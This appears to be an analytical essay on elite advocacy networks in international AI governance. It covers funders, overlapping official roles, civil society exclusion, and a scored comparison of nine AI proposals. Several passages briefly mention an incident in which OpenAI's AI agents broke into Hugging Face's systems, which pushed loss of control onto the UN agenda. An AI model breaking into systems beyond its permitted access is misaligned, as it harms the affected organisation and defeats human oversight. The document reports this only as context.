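At the New Delhi summit, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, spoke at a session on AI safety with ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and a vice-president of the World Bank. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, he warned of a "cut-throat race" between the leading AI companies. Tallinn invested early in two of them, DeepMind and Anthropic, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so he has helped to fund both the race and the campaign to slow it. Smaller groups often have trouble getting to such summits. *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* (2026), by the worldwide civil society alliance CIVICUS, cites travel costs and strict visa rules as obstacles for groups from poorer countries.

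### The resources of an elite network

An elite advocacy network is a transnational advocacy network that depends on its members' standing much more than on their numbers. It has four main resources:

- Reputation: ministers and journalists already know the members' names, so they read what the members sign.
- Access: members can talk to officials in private, often before there is a text to comment on.
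- Money: donors pay for staff, research, travel and events, sometimes for years.
- Overlapping posts: the same person campaigns for a proposal and sits on an official body that deals with the subject.

Stop Killer Robots had a Nobel laureate among its leaders, but it also relied on member groups in many countries. The Global Call for AI Red Lines is closer to an elite network, since it invites only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to sign. Of the 65 people listed with their positions on its website, about two dozen hold positions in the United States, three work for African institutions and none works for an Indian one. The organisations that signed, about 90 in all, are more varied and include groups from Gambia, Bangladesh and Nepal.

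### Overlapping posts

Several people have combined campaigning for rules or institutions on AI with official work on the same subject.

| Person | As an advocate | In an official role |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Ressa | Announced the Global Call at the UN on 22 September 2025 | Co-chair of the UN scientific panel since 3 March 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed the pause letter in March 2023 and the Global Call in September 2025 | Chair of the International AI Safety Report since November 2023; co-chair of the UN panel since 3 March 2026 |
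| Ian Bremmer | Co-wrote proposals for a scientific body on AI in August and October 2023 | Member of the UN Advisory Body from October 2023 |
| Yi Zeng | Signed the Global Call | Member of the UN Advisory Body from October 2023 |
| Sören Mindermann | Signed the Global Call | Scientific lead of the International AI Safety Report |

Ressa was a campaigner before she joined the panel, whereas Bengio already chaired the safety report when he signed the Global Call. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) gives the date of Ressa's announcement, and the United Nations' *FAQ* gives the date on which the panel's members elected her and Bengio. The campaign's website lists Bengio's post as chair of the safety report beside his name.

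Bremmer's essay came out on 16 August 2023, ten weeks before the Advisory Body started work. The United Nations lists him as a member of the body, and *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, which he wrote with Artigas and colleagues, identifies him and his co-authors as members of its executive committee. He was therefore well placed to argue within the UN for the idea he had just promoted in his essay.

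Officials risk counting the same opinion several times. The Global Call, the safety report and the UN panel all warn that people could lose control of AI. A diplomat might take them for three independent sources, although Bengio signed the first, chairs the second and co-chairs the third. The Global Call's organisers also cite the 2026 safety report's treatment of red lines as a sign of progress, without mentioning that the report's chair and scientific lead had both signed the call.

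However, Bengio can't dictate these texts. More than 100 experts worked on the safety report, and the UN panel has 40 members. The panel has published no red lines, although the campaign hoped it would. Some overlap is also hard to avoid, because few people meet all three conditions of understanding advanced AI, being able to write for governments and being famous enough to get a hearing.

### Who pays

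The Future of Life Institute, which released several of the best-known open letters, owes most of its wealth to one person. According to its 2021 accounts, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. The institute describes the gift as unconditional. Elon Musk had given it $10 million in 2015 for research on AI safety. With the governments of France and Finland, the institute was also a champion of the AI recommendations of UN Secretary-General Guterres's first technology panel, and that work contributed to his 2020 roadmap.

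Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its public grant records show how closely connected these networks are. In 2016 it gave about $5.5 million to start Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which later helped to organise the Global Call. In 2017 it promised $30 million to OpenAI and got a seat on its board. It disclosed in the grant announcement that its executive director was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic.

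The best evidence that this money influenced governments comes from the United States. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon said it ran the programme independently. That December, Politico reported that RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so some of this influence on policy was short-lived.

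Campaigners for strict rules also have much richer opponents. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, an American campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Donors' financial interests do not reliably predict what they will support. Tallinn, for example, has a stake in AI companies but warns against the race between them, which seems unlikely to protect his investment.

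The UN panel has also raised money from outside the UN. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) list its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which belongs to a philanthropy created by eBay's founder. They object that the panel has not published the amounts or conditions of the donations, or its members' interests. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* reports that Omidyar Network and two other foundations bought a combined $5 million stake in Anthropic about two years ago, and that the stake's value has since risen about 30-fold.

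A donor to the panel therefore profits if one of the companies the panel assesses does well. Tucker and colleagues say they have found no evidence of capture and do not doubt the members' integrity. They want the panel to publish each member's declaration of interests, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, and a standing committee to decide when a member should withdraw from a discussion. They also suggest that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link a particular government's money to a particular finding.

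The critics disclose their own ties. Virginia Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that recommended the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from Omidyar Network.

### Studies of who takes part

Four master's students at the Geneva Graduate Institute studied how civil society groups experienced the making of the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Code*). They identified 17 groups to contact from public lists of participants and interviewed six, for 30 to 45 minutes each. The interviewees said they lacked money for travel and for lawyers who could draft amendments. Attending online was cheaper, but they missed the informal conversations where much of the persuasion happens. Groups could not afford to hire technical experts full-time, so they relied on academics, who had little time.

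Ki and colleagues concluded that weak procedures for participation kept civil society out as much as a lack of technical knowledge did. Natorski gives an example from the Council of Europe, where governments excluded observers from the most sensitive stage of the treaty talks at the request of the United States. The interviews by Ki and colleagues are a small sample, mostly of European groups, and they record how participants felt rather than how much they influenced the texts. All six had managed to take part, so the study probably understates the obstacles for everyone else.

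CIVICUS surveyed civil society groups around the world, and the numbering of respondents suggests that more than 200 took part. Only 17% said that their organisation tries to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work. The one-third figure is the most telling because these groups want a say and do not have one, while some of the groups that do nothing may have other priorities.

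The obstacles include a lack of money and skills, language barriers and fear. A Jordanian group mentioned language, and a Nigerian respondent said that the country lacks experts who can check AI systems for bias. A respondent working in Afghanistan said that security concerns rule out any advocacy. Among all respondents, 45% complained that organisations do not reveal when and how they use AI. But not every group is excluded. CIVICUS credits Brazilian groups with pushing back successfully against a bill that industry favoured.

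Many states, as well as civil society groups, are missing from the discussion. The advisory panel for Bengio's safety report has nominees from the 30 countries that Britain invited to the Bletchley summit, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. More than 160 countries have no nominee. Anna Jobin and her colleagues found a similar pattern in 84 documents on AI ethics principles from the previous decade. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and no African or South American country had produced one on its own.

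The countries missing from these networks also have views about AI. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analyses 327 documents that four international forums published between 2015 and 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from the South-East Asian group ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific group APEC and 71 from the G20. The researchers used a language model to sort the documents by theme and then checked the quotations by hand. All four forums gave priority to the same ten themes, which included education, work, gender equality and climate but not loss of control over AI.

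Their evidence is an imperfect guide to what the South wants. The United States belongs to both APEC and the G20, and governments, not citizens, wrote the documents. The collection also ends in 2024, before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems. Still, it includes concerns that rarely appear in open letters, such as the need for rules that suit ASEAN's 117 million informal workers, who work outside formal companies and contracts.

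### Two research communities

The researchers who advise these networks are divided. AI safety researchers mostly study how advanced systems might deceive people or escape their control, while AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms, such as biased decisions. In December 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured this divide by examining co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025.

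More than 80% of the collaborations were within one community or the other. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two, so those links depend on a small number of researchers. This separation makes it easier for an organiser to produce a list of distinguished experts who all come from one side.

Co-authorship shows only who works together, and researchers who never write a paper together may still read each other's work and agree. The Global Call also crossed the divide to some extent, since its signatories include both Geoffrey Hinton and Kate Crawford, who is best known for work on the social costs of AI.

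### The legitimacy argument

Critics of elite networks use findings like these to question an agenda's legitimacy, meaning whether the people it affects have good reason to accept it.

1. Small networks of similar people, with private money behind them, choose which problems of AI governments hear about.
2. Governments and donors have limited time and money, so the chosen problems crowd out others.
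3. The international agenda is therefore skewed towards the concerns of a few people.

Critics usually complain that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. Salvaggio makes the related point that a focus on what AI systems can do "crowds out the question of who structures it to do those things". Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear why the UN panel emphasised frontier AI and covered existing harms in much less depth, and note that this emphasis matches some prominent members' research interests.

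Elite networks only partly choose which problems get international attention. They drew attention to autonomous weapons and loss of control, but governments decide what stays in a UN text, and developing countries made sure that the Global Digital Compact covered skills and access to computing power. Companies also have their own channels of influence. Common Dreams reported in July 2026 that the UN and its telecommunications agency were setting up an AI commission led by Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the members.

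Researchers have tested the claim about crowding out most directly on the public. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce participants' concern about present harms, which was much higher than their concern about catastrophe to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. But the experiments did not include officials and donors, who do have fixed budgets.

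Other evidence on crowding out is more indirect. In December 2023 Erich Grunewald, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for signs that attention to extinction had hurt work on current harms. He found none in policy initiatives, internet searches, or the followings and fundraising of people and groups concerned with current harms. Many of the forum's readers worry about extinction, so they had reason to welcome that answer. But later events also support it. The EU's AI Act banned social scoring the next year, and the summits shifted their focus from catastrophe to development.

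The summer of 2026 is harder to judge. After a real incident, loss of control became the subject of the UN panel's first brief and of a Security Council meeting. That could count as crowding out, but ignoring the incident would also have skewed the agenda.

Crowding out is most plausible in funding. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute told CIVICUS that people in India who work on red lines or guardrails for AI can find many kinds of funders, but those who ask whether the police need AI at all cannot: "There is no money for that research." This is one person's experience, and she did not say that one kind of work had taken money from the other. Researchers could test her account by comparing large donors' grants to each kind of work over several years.

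The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than critics usually draw. The agenda does seem skewed in some places, such as the choice of which research gets money, but the UN's agenda as a whole is very broad. Whether an agenda is skewed also depends on what it is compared with, and the comparison would differ depending on whether it used a poll of the world's citizens, the number of people harmed today or the expected harm of a future disaster.

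The argument is stronger when it rests on procedure rather than on crowding out. The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argued in 2022 that people had judged AI governance too much by its results and too little by its procedures, and that legitimacy requires a minimum of democracy. On this view, a network could choose the right problems and still wrong the people who had no part in choosing them. The findings on visas, language and closed meetings are therefore relevant whether or not exclusion changed the agenda.

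### Replies from the networks' defenders

Defenders first argue that AI is too technical for governments to manage without the people who build and study it. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI Power Paradox*, wrote that governments "neither understand nor control AI". They wanted companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements, though without the same rights as states. Suleyman ran an AI company, Inflection AI, at the time, so the proposal would have given him a seat. The argument is persuasive about how AI systems work but much weaker about which risks matter most, since a computer scientist has no special knowledge of what Kenyan workers should accept. The Nigerian respondent's complaint also suggests that money partly determines who becomes an expert.

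They also say that broad consultation is slow, and that AI companies would release new models during a year of hearings. Speed does matter after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it favours people who already know one another. Norway's prime minister, for example, recruited Mark Carney to the leaders' call by text message. Groups whose members need visas or interpreters can take part in a fast process only if someone has arranged these in advance.

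Another reply is that anyone can join, as with the pause letter. *Civil society*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, cites a consultation before the Paris summit in which thousands of citizens and experts prioritized red lines. The consultation is better evidence than signatures because participants could say what they wanted, whereas people can only sign a finished letter or decline. The Global Call is even less open because its staff review each request to sign.

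The most serious reply is that these networks have no elected world body to bypass. In the General Assembly, each government has one vote, whether it represents a billion people or ten thousand, and many governments were not freely elected. According to CIVICUS's own monitoring, only 7.2% of people live in countries where civic space, meaning the freedom to organise, protest and speak, is open or merely narrowed. A campaigner may therefore represent people whose government silences them.

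The absence of elected international bodies is a good reason to let unelected groups speak at the UN, but it applies at least as strongly to a human rights group in Nairobi as to a foundation in California. It also doesn't justify letting donors and official panels keep their interests private. Because voters cannot remove the members of these networks, people who defend the networks on this ground have more reason to support published declarations of interest and to pay for interpreters and travel.

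## What predicts whether a proposal is taken up

Almost every AI proposal that reached the UN had well-connected supporters, so connections alone cannot explain why governments created a scientific panel but no global fund, or why several nuclear powers promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches while talks on autonomous weapons stalled. Scholars have suggested other explanations, mostly based on studies of campaigns on weapons and human rights.

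### Seven candidate predictors

A useful predictor is something an observer could check before knowing the outcome. Research on norms suggests at least seven.

- Bodily harm: people react most strongly when something injures the innocent and only a few steps separate the cause from the injury.
- Fit with existing norms: officials can accept a new rule more easily if it extends one they already follow, because they don't have to defend a new principle.
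- A gatekeeper: when a central organisation takes up an issue, smaller groups follow and diplomats take it more seriously.
- A champion state: a government can table a text, host a conference and lobby other governments, while an NGO can only ask one to do so.
- Low cost to the leading powers: the United States and China lose little by accepting a proposal that asks little of them, and they can deprive a demanding one of most of its effect.
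- A forum without a veto: one opponent cannot stop the others where a majority, or a group of willing states, can decide.
- A shock: an accident or scandal makes a problem urgent and gives campaigners with a ready proposal an opening.

Finnemore and Sikkink use smoking to illustrate the effect of bodily harm. The norm against smoking became much stronger once people learned that second-hand smoke harms bystanders. Finnemore and Sikkink also note that Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, disagreed. He argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others that states still allow, so the nature of the harm cannot explain the taboo.

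Scholars also disagree about how wording affects uptake. Several cited by Finnemore and Sikkink expect clear and specific norms to do better than vague ones. But the vagueness of the phrase "meaningful human control" helped it spread among governments, which suggests that this is only partly true.

### Evidence from other campaigns

The political scientist Charli Carpenter did much of the research on gatekeepers. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter 2011) examines why campaigners opposed land mines and blinding lasers but paid little attention to depleted uranium and autonomous weapons. Carpenter argued that this depended less on norm entrepreneurs or states than on the best-connected organisations in the network. These gatekeepers choose the issues that others then work on.

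Human Rights Watch provided a test the next year, when it published a report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Advocates had been raising the problem since 2004 with little response, according to Carpenter's *The Politics of Advocacy* in World Politics Review. Within a month of the report, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and 30 attended its conference in London the following April. Depleted uranium and piloted drones, which were already in use, attracted no comparable campaign.

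This is good evidence because Carpenter published the theory before the event. But Human Rights Watch presumably chose an issue that it thought could succeed, so a gatekeeper's support may partly reflect an issue's chances of success rather than improve them. The theory also explains the behavior of other NGOs better than that of governments, since thirteen years of support from the best-known gatekeepers have not produced a treaty.

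Carpenter's 2014 book *"Lost" Causes* extended the argument to issues such as compensation for civilians harmed in lawful military attacks. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, Carpenter rejects the idea that advocates have equal power and asks why some issues "fall through the cracks". In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and three colleagues reported on focus groups with people who worked in this field. Participants mentioned five kinds of influence on their choices, including the qualities of the person promoting an issue and the wider political context. When they judged particular issues, though, they talked mostly about the issue itself and relations between organisations in the network. Participants made these choices in their own work, although people do not always know or admit their reasons.

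Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, drew a random sample of 900 organisations that dealt with the UN, its environment programme or one of three regional bodies. They counted business associations as NGOs. Between December 2011 and July 2012, 423 of the groups completed a questionnaire in which they rated their own influence on policy from 1 to 10.

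At the UN, two things mattered most. A group's rating rose by 0.38 points for each step on a seven-step scale of how often it gave officials expertise and information, and by 0.52 points for each step on a four-step scale of access to decision-makers. A group with the highest score on both would therefore rate itself about 3.8 points above a similar group with the lowest:

(0.38 × 6) + (0.52 × 3) = 3.84

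Access was the most consistent predictor of influence across all five organisations. At the UN, neither the number of staff nor efforts to mobilise public opinion made a measurable difference. In the three regional bodies, groups that campaigned more in public reported less influence, perhaps because they had turned to the public after officials ignored them. A French diplomat told the researchers that a message "has to be calibrated so that it can fit into the diplomatic process".

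These are self-ratings, so a group that feels important may overstate both its access and its influence. Because they come from a single moment, they also can't rule out that officials give access to groups that are already influential. The researchers interviewed 19 diplomats and UN officials and found no sign that particular types of group exaggerated, which makes overstatement less of a concern but doesn't show whether access or influence came first. Money may also determine which groups reach the UN at all. About half of the organisations that declined the telephone survey said they lacked the resources to take part.

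Access to officials explains little about which AI proposals were taken up, because nearly all of their advocates had it. Altman, Bengio and Bremmer could all reach senior UN officials, yet their proposals had very different results.

Public attention might explain more. *Salience and the emergence of international norms* (Rosert 2018) compares napalm with cluster munitions. American forces used both on a large scale in Vietnam, and governments discussed both in the talks leading to the 1980 weapons convention. The convention restricted napalm and other incendiary weapons but not cluster munitions.

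Rosert counted references to the two weapons in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* from 1945 to 1980, and in debates at the UN and the Red Cross. The newspapers gave napalm 7.3 times as much attention and reported 14 times as many protests and other public actions against it. During the Korean War, napalm had been in the news for about a year before anyone blamed its users, and for almost two years before people organised against it. So attention can lead to campaigns as well as result from them.

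The Soviet Union would accept the rules on incendiary weapons only if the United States did, and the United States gave way in the last days of the conference. Great powers can therefore yield even in a forum that works by consensus. But napalm and cluster munitions are only two cases, and the campaign against napalm also benefited from people's particular horror of burning to death. States still banned cluster munitions in 2008, so lack of attention delayed that norm but did not prevent it.

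Research on AI has so far tended to forecast rather than test. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, compares four models for governing AI: aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software. They differ in how central the institutions are, how strictly rules are enforced, and how much private companies lead. The comparison helps show which arrangements go together, but not what persuades governments to adopt them. Schiff does record one effect of a shock, when the sudden popularity of generative AI in late 2022 took European lawmakers largely by surprise and they had to revise a law that was already well advanced.

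### An agency like the nuclear one

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict what they released. In June António Guterres said he favoured the idea but pointed out that only member states could create it.

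His own Advisory Body hesitated, and its final report in 2024 treated an agency only as something that might become necessary later.

A weakness of the nuclear comparison is that IAEA inspectors count uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI equivalent of the IAEA was unlikely because it is so hard to control how the technology spreads. Supporters of such an agency can answer that advanced chips are physical objects from very few factories, so it could monitor large computing centres instead of files. That would work for training the biggest models, but less well for running copies of finished ones.

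The other weakness is political, because an agency for frontier AI would demand more of the leading powers than the IAEA did. The United States proposed the IAEA in 1953, four years before it opened, partly to share civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to build bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections but put no such duty on the five recognised nuclear powers, so those powers were promoting an agency that would mostly inspect other countries. An agency for frontier AI would have to start with companies in the United States and China.

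Scholars also disagree about whether a central body is a good idea. Schiff cites Cihon and colleagues, who thought that a central body could reduce costs and make coordination easier, but that separate institutions might be harder to capture and less likely to fail all at once.

The idea came back in February 2026, when Altman said at the New Delhi summit that the world "urgently" needed regulation and suggested a body similar to the IAEA to coordinate it, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). By September, after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, the idea had more supporters, including a candidate for UN chief, as AFP reported in *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The next day, Robinson and Üzümcü argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments had managed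 global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and should now do the same for AI.

Company heads were also asking governments to act. Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed Dario Amodei's call to slow development but had not helped work out the details. The Associated Press, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026), wrote that Altman and Amodei had "pleaded" with the UN when they addressed the Security Council on 23 September.

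The 22 leaders who published their call that week proposed much less than OpenAI had in 2023, since they did not say that the institution they wanted to explore could inspect a laboratory or stop a release. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the appeals but thought the urgency required "practical solutions".

Washington has preferred a different approach. In September, Donald Trump gathered leading executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). In the same report, Guterres calls for independent oversight of the framework he wants but does not specifically ask for an agency. The idea also loses an advocate with his departure. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues regard the choice of his successor as critical for AI governance in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations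 and the Future of AI* (2026).

### Human control over nuclear launch

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. A system that acted on such a warning automatically might have started a nuclear war. This example connects a machine's mistake to mass death in fewer steps than most arguments about AI do.

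In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge required little change because it described existing practice. American officials included it in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but left it out of the version they opened to other countries that November.

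China had not joined the three Western powers' 2022 pledge. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower than the pledge because it covered the decision but not the warning systems that inform it, so an officer with four minutes to act on an AI's recommendation would still formally be in control. A month later, Congress included a similar principle in the annual defence act as a statement of policy.

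In 2025, Mexico brought a resolution to the General Assembly urging nuclear-armed states to keep human control and oversight of command systems that include AI until they give up nuclear weapons. It passed in committee, although the United States and Russia voted against it.

The American vote looks inconsistent with the Lima statement, which has at least two possible explanations. The Assembly text covered more than the launch decision, and it came from states without nuclear weapons that also want the nuclear powers to disarm. Trump had also replaced Biden by then, and his officials opposed a milder resolution on military AI too. One vote is not enough to tell whether the text, the forum or the president made the difference. Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 suggests that Trump's government will still discuss human involvement in military decisions directly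 with China.

Although the principle was clearly taken up, campaigners probably deserve little credit for it. Many of them wanted a pledge on nuclear launches, but the armed forces concerned already required a human decision and had their own reasons to keep that requirement.

### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people who pass a camera with a list of wanted people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, two computer scientists, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from identifying suspects, but the test drew attention to errors in both. In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition.

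The murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 was the main shock. It was unrelated to facial recognition, but it led to huge protests against police racism, and reporters soon found that Detroit police had arrested an innocent Black man, Robert Williams, because of a false facial recognition match. That June, IBM left the facial recognition business, Microsoft refused to sell the technology to American police until there was a federal law governing it, and Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, later extending the suspension indefinitely.

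In September 2021, the UN human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places, at least until authorities could show that they met privacy standards and that the systems were accurate and did not discriminate. No UN body in which governments vote has adopted such a moratorium.

Supporters of a ban on automated recognition did better in Europe, where the Reclaim Your Face coalition campaigned from 2020. Its petition to the European Commission collected fewer than 100,000 of the million signatures it needed, which fits the finding by Tallberg and colleagues that public mobilisation does little by itself. But in October 2021 the European Parliament voted 377 to 248 for a ban on police use of automated recognition in public places, and it repeated the demand when it amended the AI Act in 2023. By then Italy had suspended most new recognition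 cameras in public places.

The final EU law bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and trafficking victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or independent authority normally has to approve it first. The ban has applied since February 2025 and does not cover national security. Campaigners complained that the exceptions were so wide that police would install the cameras anyway. Defenders of the law could answer that a total ban would not have won enough governments' support.

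Elsewhere, police kept using facial recognition or returned to it. New Orleans partly lifted its ban in 2022. The *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates reported that British police scanned about 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023. The campaign changed a law that covers 27 countries, but it did not change the practices of the technology's largest users.

### Nine proposals compared

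The first table scores nine proposals on Keck and Sikkink's five levels of influence, as of December 2026. A score of 2 means the proposal clearly reached that level, 1 means it did so partly or only in some countries, and 0 means it did not. The scientific panel has no score for policy or behaviour because its supporters wanted an institution, not a rule of conduct.

| Proposal | Agenda | Stated positions | Procedures | Policy | Behaviour |
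|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Mandatory testing | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human control of nuclear launch | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Moratorium on live facial recognition | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Global fund for AI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| International AI agency | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Binding red lines | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
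| Superintelligence prohibition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Governments have adopted at least part of each of the first four proposals, as an institution or a rule, and none of the other five. Eight of the nine clearly reached the agenda, so reaching it does little to predict adoption.

The second table scores the same proposals on the seven predictors. A score of 2 means the condition was clearly present, 1 means it was partly present, and 0 means it was absent.

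| Proposal | Bodily harm | Fit | Gatekeeper | Champion state | Low cost | No veto | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mandatory testing | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Human control of nuclear launch | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Moratorium on live facial recognition | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| *Average of these four* | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
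| Treaty on autonomous weapons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Global fund for AI | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| International AI agency | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Binding red lines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Superintelligence prohibition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *Average of these five* | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

In the second table, a large gap between the two rows of averages means that the condition was more common among the proposals that governments adopted. The gap is widest for low cost to the leading powers, at 1.05, followed by fit with existing norms at 0.80 and a champion state at 0.70. It is 0.55 for a forum without a veto.

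The scientific panel shows how these conditions can work together. It had a familiar model in the climate panel, imposed no obligations on companies or armies, and needed only the General Assembly's approval. Mandatory testing also had precedents, in medicines and aircraft, but it progressed mainly in the EU, which could pass a law without American or Chinese consent.

The fund is a useful contrast to the panel because it had most of the same advantages. UN India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address* reports that Guterres asked for the fund again in New Delhi, warning that AI's future should not depend on "the whims of a few billionaires". But no rich country led the effort. Poorer countries wanted the fund and could outvote the donors, but the Assembly can't make anyone contribute.

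The two groups differ little on bodily harm and gatekeepers, with gaps of 0.15 and 0.30. The treaty on autonomous weapons scores 2 on both and has still not reached the policy stage. Keck and Sikkink's claim concerned campaigns to change conduct, so this does not refute it. Their theory hardly applies to a panel of scientists, which neither injures nor directly protects anyone. Carpenter's theory concerns which issues a network takes up, and eight of the nine proposals had already passed that stage.

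Contrary to expectation, the proposals that failed scored higher on the shock predictor, on average, than those that were taken up. Timing probably explains most of this. The agency, the red lines and the superintelligence prohibition all gained from the incident at Hugging Face, but governments have had less than five months to respond to it.

### How far to trust the scores

The table has nine cases and seven predictors. A statistical model with a weight for each predictor and a constant would estimate eight numbers from nine cases, so it could fit almost any pattern. Comparing averages avoids that problem but cannot separate the effects of conditions that occur together. For example, supporters of low-cost proposals can more easily find a champion and a suitable forum, so some of the apparent effect of a champion may be due to low cost.

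Anyone who scores a proposal after learning what happened to it may also see advantages in the successful ones that were less obvious at the time. This bias especially affects scores for how little a proposal demands of governments, because governments make proposals less demanding by weakening them. The scientific panel would have scored lower on this measure if its mandate had kept military AI. The nine proposals also exclude hundreds that never reached a diplomat, and a study that included those might find that access or a gatekeeper matters most after all.

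The ranking is fragile, because changing one judgement can reorder it. Someone could reasonably move human control of nuclear launch to the second group, since the nuclear powers promised only what they already did. The gap for low cost would then fall from 1.05 to 0.50, while the gap for a forum without a veto would rise from 0.55 to 0.83 and become the widest. The gap for fit with existing norms would change less, from 0.80 to 0.67.

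Researchers could reduce these problems by scoring proposals before governments decide on them. For example, two people could independently score the framework that Guterres wants by the end of 2027, or the instrument on autonomous weapons that the Geneva experts must draft by 2028. Publishing the scores now would prevent anyone from adjusting them to fit the outcome.
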